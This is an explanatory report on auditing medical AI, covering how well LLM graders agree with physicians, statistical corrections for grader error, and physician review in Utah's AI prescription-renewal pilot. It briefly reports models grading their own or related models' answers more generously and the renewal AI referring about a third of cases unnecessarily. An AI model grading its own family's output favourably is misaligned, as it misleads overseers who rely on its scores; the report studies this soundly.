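OpenAI compared its grader's decisions with 60,896 physician grades of whether replies met 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) reports that the grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 replies and got 0.707.

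F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Simple agreement would be misleading because replies meet most criteria. If physicians marked 80 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

Macro-F1 doesn't show which way a grader errs. Two graders could have the same macro-F1 as OpenAI's and produce very different scores:

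| Out of 100 criteria | Balanced grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and grader both mark as met | 70 | 59 |
| Only the physicians mark as met | 10 | 21 |
| Only the grader marks as met | 9 | 3 |
| Neither marks as met | 11 | 17 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.709** | **0.709** |
| **Share the grader marks as met** | **79%** | **62%** |

*MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. But when Gemma graded one of OpenAI's open models, it gave higher scores than OpenAI's grader on the full test and scores 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. No single adjustment could convert one grader's scores into the other's, so the paper compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

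The physician check also covers only the consensus criteria, which are shared across conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, these made up 15% of the 41,180 criteria applied. The other 85% were each written for one specific conversation and often concern a particular drug or symptom, so agreement on the consensus criteria is weaker evidence that the grader applies the conversation-specific ones correctly.

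### HealthBench Professional

In 2026 OpenAI released a version for clinicians' work, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. It has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and GPT-5.4 grades the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks came from physicians red-teaming the models, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched at the same time, scored 59.0, while physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

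This doesn't establish that the product gives better advice than a physician. Rubrics favor answers that cover more points, and 39% of the criteria in the original HealthBench concern completeness. Physicians working without AI scored only 0.13 on that test, according to Inspect Evals. The low score probably reflects how briefly physicians write as much as their medical knowledge. OpenAI also built both the test and the product, and the product runs on the same model that did the grading.

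OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison rated by physicians instead of the automated grader. One group of physicians wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians rated 3,500 replies from that group and from models. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, above the physicians' replies. This is better evidence of how models compare with physicians, though OpenAI ran the comparison itself and doesn't report how well the panel's members agreed.

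The software that delivers the questions can change the score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's medical agent on HealthBench Professional. In 115 of the 525 tasks the user asks a follow-up question, but the standard test software passed on only the last message. An agent might receive a request for "a table" without learning what should be in it. Sending the whole conversation raised the unchanged agent's score by 5 to 6 points. The final version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent runs on Gemini models, so part of that gap could come from the Gemini grader favouring output from related models.

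### Where graders and physicians part ways

Agreement between automated graders and experts depends heavily on the kind of task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, though these figures combine different measures. Physicians also disagree with each other more about reasoning, so low agreement there doesn't necessarily mean that the grader is at fault.

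Automated grading agrees more closely with experts when each judgement is broken into small yes-or-no questions. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a tree of such questions with an overall score based on general principles, using six experts as the reference. Agreement on answers' scores was 0.291 with the overall score and 0.876 with the tree, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers were testing their own method, but the gain is too large to dismiss, and Changi General Hospital got a similar benefit from splitting its summaries into eight facts.

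Several automated graders are stricter than physicians. Every grader considered for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, gave lower scores than the physicians' reference labels. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on positive criteria (0.768) than on negative ones (0.920), apparently because physicians were more likely than GPT-5 to mark the positive ones as met.

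In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had nine models and a panel of ten physicians judge answers to medical exam questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. The best model reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.709 that physicians reached. But four of the five models that graded their own answers graded them more generously than models from other families did.

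Physicians abstained from judging more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine graders abstained in at most 0.51% of cases. A rule that sends a case to a physician when the grader abstains would therefore almost never apply. Disagreement between two graders from different model families is a more promising trigger, although both can make the same mistake.

Some grading mistakes can only be found with a deliberate check. Gumus sent the grader empty answers, expecting it to mark every criterion as not met. For 14 of the first 30 questions, it penalised the empty answer for refusing to help. Gumus rewrote the criterion to require an explicit refusal, which fixed the problem. This test needs no physicians and would be worth running on any rubric.

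### Errors that no criterion covers

All these comparisons test whether the grader applies the criteria correctly, but they can't show whether the criteria cover the errors that matter. In the insulin example, a reply could give the wrong blood-sugar level for treating an emergency and still score 22 out of 22, unless the grader counted the mistake as invented information.

To test this, *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used copies of a model's answers in which other models had inserted one error each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a fabricated study, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The benchmark's own rubric and grader then scored both versions.

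On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the original answer and the version with the error most often tied. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. A rubric that always detected the error would get 1, and one that never detected it would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the version with the error. HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5, probably because its questions in this sample had about two criteria each, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

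Wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers all agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. Physicians writing a rubric can't list every number a reply might get wrong. Two other graders produced the same pattern, so a better grader probably wouldn't solve the problem. The physicians and the grader work from the same list, so both miss errors it leaves out.

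Farrow and colleagues tried a different check on 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score. Software split each answer into claims and looked for evidence for each. It isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right, but physicians would have to read more than half of all answers to find out.

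### A grader with too many false alarms

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity directly. The study gave four models clinical questions, many with important details removed. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to consider whether it had enough information. The grader, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged answers that gave a definite diagnosis or treatment without enough evidence. It flagged 49.3% of answers to the ordinary prompt and 24.7% of answers to the second prompt.

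With a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, the improvement was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 unsafe, while Sonnet alone rated 15 unsafe.

Three physicians then reviewed answers without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had labelled them. Unsafe answers were rare in the first two batches, so Afrasyab assembled a third batch of 72 answers from the conditions most likely to produce unsafe ones, without looking at the graders' labels. The physicians could judge 66 of these, and eight were unsafe according to at least one physician. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged seven of those eight. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.53 to 0.98, so it might miss almost half of unsafe answers or very few. It had flagged all six answers that a majority of physicians called unsafe.

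The grader's specificity was 0.55, so it flagged 45% of the safe answers. About four in five of its flags were false alarms. Such a grader could still be useful as a filter, since physicians would have to read only about half of the answers, but the share of answers it flags is a very poor estimate of the share that are unsafe.

### Correcting the flagged rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw flagged rate is generally biased unless the grader is perfect. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 400 (4%) are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The grader flags 320 of the unsafe answers and 480 of the 9,600 safe ones. The flagged rate is therefore 800 out of 10,000, or 8%, which is twice the true rate.

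An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards with what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the estimated share of unsafe answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The numerator is the observed flag rate (8%) minus the rate expected if every answer were safe (5%). The denominator is the grader's flag rate for unsafe answers (80%) minus its flag rate for safe ones (5%).

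When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. The same 8% would imply a true rate of 1.4% if the specificity were 0.93, and 6.5% if it were 0.97. The correction also becomes unstable with a weak grader because its denominator gets close to zero.

The error rates must come from answers like the ones being corrected. In Afrasyab's figures, a sensitivity of 7/8 and a specificity of 0.55 correct the 49.3% flagged under the ordinary prompt to about 10%, but they correct the 24.7% flagged under the cautious prompt to about −48%, which is impossible. To flag so few of the cautious-prompt answers, the grader must have had a specificity of at least 0.75 on them, so the rates from the physicians' batch don't apply.

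The same issue affects OpenAI's report that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI gives no error rates for its monitor, but suppose it catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. A 71% fall in the flagged rate, say from 4% to 1.16%, would then mean that the true rate had fallen from 3.8% to 0.2%, or by about 95%. But if the newer model's mistakes are harder for the monitor to spot, the real improvement could be smaller than 71%.

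### Combining the grader with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference skips the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels every output, experts label a random sample, and the auditor adds two numbers:

estimate = grader's average over all outputs + average of (expert's label − grader's label) in the sample

The same grader flags 8% of the 10,000 outputs as unsafe. Suppose experts label 400 of those outputs and call 16 unsafe, while the grader flags 32 of the same 400. The average difference between the expert and grader labels is (16 − 32) / 400, or −4 percentage points, so the estimated unsafe rate is 8% − 4% = 4%.

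The method removes the grader's bias, but it can make the estimate less precise. If the auditor ignored the grader and used only the 400 expert labels, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400), or 0.98 percentage points. Adding this grader raises the standard error to about 1.20 points.

The reason is that the grader and the experts disagree too often. The grader misses 20% of the unsafe outputs, which is 0.8% of all outputs, and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, which is 4.8% of all outputs. So they disagree on 5.6% of outputs, although only 4% are unsafe. Instead of estimating how often outputs are unsafe, the auditor now has to estimate how often and in which direction the grader is wrong, which is harder.

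The calculation confirms this. Each disagreement counts as +1 or −1, and the average difference is −0.04, so the variance of the differences is 0.056 − 0.04², or 0.0544. The experts' labels alone have a variance of only 0.0384. The grader's labels have a variance of 0.0736, so the standard error is √(0.0544 / 400 + 0.0736 / 10,000), or 1.20 points.

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 disagrees with the experts on only 1.4% of outputs. It cuts the standard error to about 0.62 points, and an auditor relying on experts alone would need about 1,000 labels to match that. With the weaker grader, the 400 labels give only as much precision as about 270 would with experts alone.

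Tuned versions of the method avoid this loss by giving the grader a weight between 0 and 1:

estimate = weight × grader's average over all outputs + average of (expert's label − weight × grader's label) in the sample

A weight of 0 gives the experts' average, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Any fixed weight produces an unbiased estimate, because the second term cancels, on average, what the grader adds in the first. The auditor can therefore choose the weight that gives the smallest variance, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes. For the weaker grader, the best weight is about 0.38, and the standard error falls to 0.83 points. This grader's labels contain useful information, but at full weight they add too many false alarms.

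| Standard error, in percentage points | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 expert labels alone | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 400 labels | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worst here because it needs a separate estimate of sensitivity, which rests on only 16 unsafe outputs, and because small errors in the specificity can change its result a lot. This fits the theoretical comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which identifies conditions under which prediction-powered methods are strictly more precise in large samples.

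In practice the auditor has to estimate the best weight from the same labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that the guarantee of doing no worse than experts alone holds only for large samples, and that earlier research found prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse with very few labels. The software it presents requires at least 15 labelled items. That is far too few for rare failures, since if 4% of outputs were unsafe, a random sample of 15 would contain no unsafe ones 54% of the time.

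The sample also has to be random, or the auditor has to correct for how it was drawn. If experts labelled only the outputs that the weaker grader flagged, they would find 60% of the flags wrong, and the formula would give 8% − 60%, or −52%. The same condition would apply to estimates from physicians' review of a live service, such as Utah's AI prescription renewals.

Neither correction identifies which answers are unsafe. In the example, the grader misses 80 unsafe answers, which remain among the 9,200 unflagged ones even if the auditor's estimate of 4% is exactly right. To prevent individual harms, an audit still needs a more sensitive grader or more human review.

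### Checking the experts

Both corrections assume the experts' labels are correct. If experts wrongly called 2% of safe outputs unsafe, they would report a rate of 5.9% when the true rate was 4%. Labelling more outputs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

Afrasyab's study contains a clear case of bad labels. One batch consisted of 90 answers, chosen mostly because the two graders disagreed about them. One physician called 87.8% of these answers unsafe, up from 5.8% in an earlier batch. The physician gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 and reported none as cut off, while the other two physicians reported 17 and 19. Afrasyab discarded that physician's labels for the batch. The remaining two agreed with each other on 97% of the answers they could judge, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers.

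The decision to exclude the reviewer looks right, because the copied reasons and unnoticed cut-off answers are signs of careless work whatever the labels were. But it removed the only reviewer who tended to agree with GPT-5.4-nano, and it would be easier to trust if Afrasyab had set a rule for excluding reviewers before seeing any labels. In the later batch, where the grader caught seven of eight, all three physicians' labels counted, though one physician was slightly stricter and agreed less closely with the other two.

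Careful experts also disagree with each other. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, paired reviewers agreed 69% of the time on whether an error would change the patient's care. Most disagreements concerned four types of error, such as overconfidence and unnecessary urgency, and agreement on the other errors was 84%. The physicians in the German study had an average kappa of 0.612 with each other, even though they could see a reference answer. Gumus cites a commercial evaluation programme in which two human reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, enough to make an average product look good or bad depending on the reviewer.

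Many studies had too few human evaluators to have much chance of detecting such problems. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, the 36 studies that involved human evaluators had a median of three, and another 13 studies involved none. If one of three evaluators is careless, a third of the labels come from that person, and if a study has only one evaluator, nobody can tell whether that person is strict or careless.

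Auditors can check experts much as they check graders. At least two experts should independently label some of the same outputs. Auditors can also include a few outputs with known errors, and repeat some earlier outputs to see whether an expert labels them the same way again. These checks take expert time that could go towards a larger sample, but 300 labels of known quality are probably more useful than 400 of unknown quality.

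Some newer studies also separate calibration from testing. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 110 of their 300 medical cases for physicians' ratings and calibration, and kept the other 190 for the final test. Gumus has frozen a set of 52 answers for physicians to grade without knowing which model wrote them, and has published in advance the rule for choosing the main grader. The physicians' grades are not yet available, so the scores published so far depend on automated graders and on rubrics that Gumus drafted alone.

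### Dermatologists and altered images

Physicians can also help explain why a system fails. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from less dangerous marks that look similar. Generative software altered images of skin until a classifier changed its prediction. Dermatologists then compared the versions, described what had changed, and said whether the change was medically meaningful.

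Some of the changes involved features a dermatologist would also consider, such as the pattern of pigment within the mark. Others should have been irrelevant, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. A classifier that responds to colour balance might give a different answer about the same mole when a clinic changes its camera or lighting. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this if all its pictures came from similar cameras.

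Both layers are needed because the software can show which changes affect the prediction but not whether they make medical sense. A dermatologist can judge that, but couldn't tell from ordinary pictures which features the classifier uses. Unlike a rubric, this combination doesn't require anyone to list the possible faults beforehand.

The software may change several features at once, making it hard to tell which one mattered, and the altered images don't show how many real patients would get a wrong result. An auditor could measure that by photographing the same marks under different lighting and counting how often the prediction changes. This would turn the dermatologists' observation into an automated test that a developer could repeat after every update.

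## Utah's AI prescription renewals: physician review that shrinks in stages

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. At first, physicians check every renewal before the prescription goes out. Later they check renewals only afterwards, and eventually only a small sample. Any organisation that starts with heavy expert review will probably want to reduce it. It then has to decide how much evidence each reduction needs, and what to do if the results get worse.

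The plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in its title, the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025. It waives certain licensing rules for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

### How a renewal works

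A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. A chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and collects information about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy.

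The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including vitamin E and the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The system can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, looks clinically complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription for a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician.

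An automated grader also reviews every conversation. The agreement doesn't require anyone to calibrate this grader against the physicians, so it is unclear how reliable its approvals are.

### How many cases physicians review

The agreement sets three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
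| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of these numbers differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also applies the counts to each group of medicines. The agreement instead counts patients across the whole programme, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) correctly reports. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in stage two, but under the agreement physicians review every decision in that stage, and sampling starts in stage three.

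The difference is large because the drug list has nine classes. If each class is counted separately, physicians would review 2,250 patients' renewals before release and another 9,000 afterwards. If all classes share one count, stage one would cover little more than one patient per drug on average.

A single count also gives very little information about the riskier drugs. Suppose 10 of the first 250 patients take a drug that prevents blood clots. If physicians find no errors among those 10, the error rate for that class could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Utah could have required separate counts for the few classes where a mistake is most dangerous, though counts for every class would take a long time to complete.

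### What each stage can show

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest plausible error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Cases reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if physicians find none | Chance of meeting an error if the true rate is 0.5% |
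|---|---|---|
| 250 (stage one) | 1.2% | 71% |
| 1,000 (stage two) | 0.3% | 99% |
| 100 (a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals) | 3.0% | 39% |
| 50 (a 5% sample of 1,000 renewals) | 5.8% | 22% |

The table counts one renewal per patient. Some patients renew several drugs, which gives physicians more to review, but one patient's renewals aren't independent. If the chatbot misses that someone has developed kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with each of their drugs.

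Review can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy only in stage one. In stage two, a physician can still contact the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug. Stage two provides the best estimate of the error rate, though, because it covers four times as many patients.

In stage three, physicians review only a 10% sample of renewals, so they will never see most of the errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 renewals contain about five errors, and the sample will include half an error on average. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would need six months of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and the system would have made about 30 errors by then.

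The pilot has been much smaller than that. By September the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, an average of fewer than 67 a month. A 10% sample would cover about seven renewals a month and have a 3% chance of including an error. While the numbers are low, a fixed minimum, such as 100 reviews a month or every renewal if there are fewer, would work better than a percentage.

### Why physicians' agreement is both 91% and 97%

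In May the state published results for the first five months, all from stage one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.

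A second physician then looked at the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. These percentages imply the following results for 1,000 requests:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
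| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The 91% is therefore 655 out of 720, and the 97% is 698 out of 720. The 91% is the better measure of agreement, because the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also read the 655 approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only 622 of the 720, or 86%.

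Neither percentage can be converted into an error rate, because the physicians may be too cautious when they ask for a laboratory result or miss something when they approve a renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, which is consistent with the disagreement among physicians in other studies of medical AI.

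The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In stage one they approved renewals the AI had already prepared, so their opinions were probably not fully independent of its recommendation. Amsterdam had a similar problem when an employee checked applications after seeing the model's label.

The review covered both the cases the AI recommended for renewal and those it referred to a physician, so the state could see mistaken recommendations as well as unnecessary referrals. Reviewers judged that about a third of the referrals did not need a physician's attention. The state welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

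### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April, shortly before those results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The late notice was a poor start, since the agreement provides for sharing the benchmarking results with the board.

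The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and they invited the board to examine the results with them. They also said that the board, which is advisory, should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

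The state's argument is reasonable for stage one but doesn't justify stages two and three, when prescriptions go out without a physician's approval. Those stages are the purpose of the pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing all orders as of July, but that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The board's objection partly concerns the purpose of a renewal. A physician who sees a patient to renew one drug may notice an unrelated problem, and an error rate for renewals would not count the problems missed without that visit. But many ordinary renewals involve no such visit. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that covering physicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the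 prescriber's approval. It also cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones that reviewers had checked in the same way. Amsterdam made a similar comparison when it measured its caseworkers' bias alongside its model's. Without a comparison group, Utah can learn how often physicians object to the AI's renewals, but not whether patients would have been safer without the AI.

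### Missing medical records

The office's memo dealt mainly with gaps in the chatbot's information about patients. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a hospital stay. The chatbot can ask about these, but patients may not know the answers. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes, that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

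The same gap weakens the physician review, because physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals are unsafe, 12 of them only because of a test result that neither the AI nor the physician has. A perfect reviewer would find the other eight and report an error rate of 0.8% instead of 2%, and reviewing more cases in the same way would not correct this underestimate.

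The office considered three policies: requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or hold a free video appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of these, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose to encourage patients, partly because a requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, whom the service might help most. It also argued that the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

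That last argument is weak. The memo itself gives kidney tests for people taking metformin, a drug on the list, as an example of useful information in a full record. It also proposes that patients should have a recent blood test on file for the diuretic chlorthalidone, and current laboratory results before they can get certain blood thinners. Both kinds of drug were on the list when the service started.

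The office's other proposals were more cautious. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drug list, and to require extra questions and regular physician visits for patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. It also wanted Doctronic to drop a disclaimer of malpractice liability from its terms of service. According to the state's later slides, one drug has come off the list.

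Utah could estimate how much the missing records matter by having reviewers obtain full records for a random sample of consenting patients. The reviewers would judge each renewal first from the AI's information alone, then again with the full record. If their judgements often changed, the 91% and 97% would both be too optimistic.

### Independent review

*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of a March commentary by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since started one, and the slides now list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

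The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page with an update from about three months into the pilot, mentions a third-party red-teaming report that found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk.

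More figures came out in October, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and the radio station KUER published the findings. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most.

This is a surprisingly low share if the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures cover different periods and may also have different denominators. Many people might ask for a drug that isn't on the list, fail the identity check or give up partway, and the 72% may include only requests that reached a decision. If so, the pilot has saved physicians less work than the 72% suggests.

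Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. Because they come from outside the company, they are an improvement on Doctronic's own physicians, though they have less time and authority than a paid auditor would. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both physicians disagreed with the AI. These may be the 3% of cases outside the 97% agreement rate, since 13 is 3% of about 430.

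Utah seems to have learned from the criticism. When it launched further pilots in October, including one for acne care and one for physical therapy after childbirth, it also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### A rule for tightening review again

Utah's stages only relax physician review. A rule for tightening it has to be applied as each result comes in, since waiting for 1,000 cases could expose many patients to a faulty system. But repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If officials ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year would be 46%.

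A running score avoids this. Suppose the state accepts an error rate of 1% but wants to know if it reaches 3%. The score starts at 1, and after each review the state multiplies it by the probability of that result at a 3% error rate, divided by its probability at 1%:

- for an error, 0.03 / 0.01 = 3
- for a correct renewal, 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98

The state raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. After 100 reviews, the score is 3⁴ × 0.98⁹⁶, or about 11, with four errors and 3⁵ × 0.98⁹⁵, or about 35, with five. Four errors are still enough to raise the alarm if the fourth comes by about the 70th review, because the score reaches 20 at that point.

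The chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long the state keeps checking. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, so it may rise by luck but doesn't grow on average.

If 1,000 gamblers each start with $1, make fair bets and stop if they reach $20, the group will still have $1,000 on average at any later time. No gambler can have less than nothing, so on average at most 50 of them can have reached $20. Otherwise those gamblers alone would hold more than $1,000 on average. This 5% limit holds however many bets they make. If the true error rate is below 1%, the bets are unfavourable and false alarms are even less likely.

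### How soon the alarm would come

If the true error rate is 3%, the score takes about 260 reviews on average to reach 20. In stage two, this would usually happen well before physicians had reviewed all 1,000 patients. With a 10% sample, physicians would reach 260 reviews after 2,600 renewals. Those renewals would contain about 78 errors, and physicians would have seen about eight of them. At seven reviews a month, the alarm would take about three years, which is longer than the agreement can last even with an extension.

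Careless review greatly delays the alarm. If physicians overlook a third of the errors, a true error rate of 3% looks like 2%, which is between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. The alarm then takes more than 1,500 reviews on average to sound.

The state also has to define an error before it starts counting. If every request for more information counts as an error, the 9% of renewals that the first physicians didn't approve would set off the alarm quickly. If only serious harm to a patient counts, the score would have fallen steadily, because nobody had reported any such harm by the time of the state's update.

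A reasonable middle course is to count a renewal as an error when both physicians object. With 13 such cases in 430 reviews, the score would end at about 320, far above the alarm level, while with 13 in 600 it would end at about 10. The number of reviewed renewals therefore matters as much as the number of objections, and the state should publish both.

### Adaptive monitoring

The response can increase in stages as the score rises. For example, the sample could grow from 10% to 50% at a score of 5, and review before release could return at a score of 20. By the same reasoning as before, at most 20% of programmes with an acceptable error rate would ever reach a score of 5. False alarms at this level would give physicians extra work but would not interrupt anyone's treatment.

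Only randomly chosen cases should count towards the score, as with the estimates from expert labels. Physicians should still read the cases that the automated grader or a pharmacist flags.

The same method can help decide when to relax the review, and it is stricter than moving on after a fixed number of patients. The state would keep a second score, dividing it by 3 for each error and by 0.98 for each correct renewal, and move to the next stage when the score reached 20. Reaching 20 would take at least 147 correct renewals in a row. After 250 reviews the score would be about 54 with one error and about 17 with two, so one more error could keep the programme in stage one.

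A long run of good results makes the alarm slower to detect a later rise in errors. After 500 reviews with five errors, the original score is about 0.01. If a software update then raised the error rate to 3%, the score would need about 600 more reviews to reach 20. The state should therefore reset the score to 1 after every significant update. Each reset adds up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, but without it, the old version's good record could delay the detection of problems in the new one.

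### What the agreement has instead

The agreement has no alarm of this kind. It lists measures for each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients ask for a physician, but sets no numerical targets. It also has no rule for returning to an earlier stage. Some measures, such as the share of requests the AI approves and the time a renewal takes, could improve while safety got worse.

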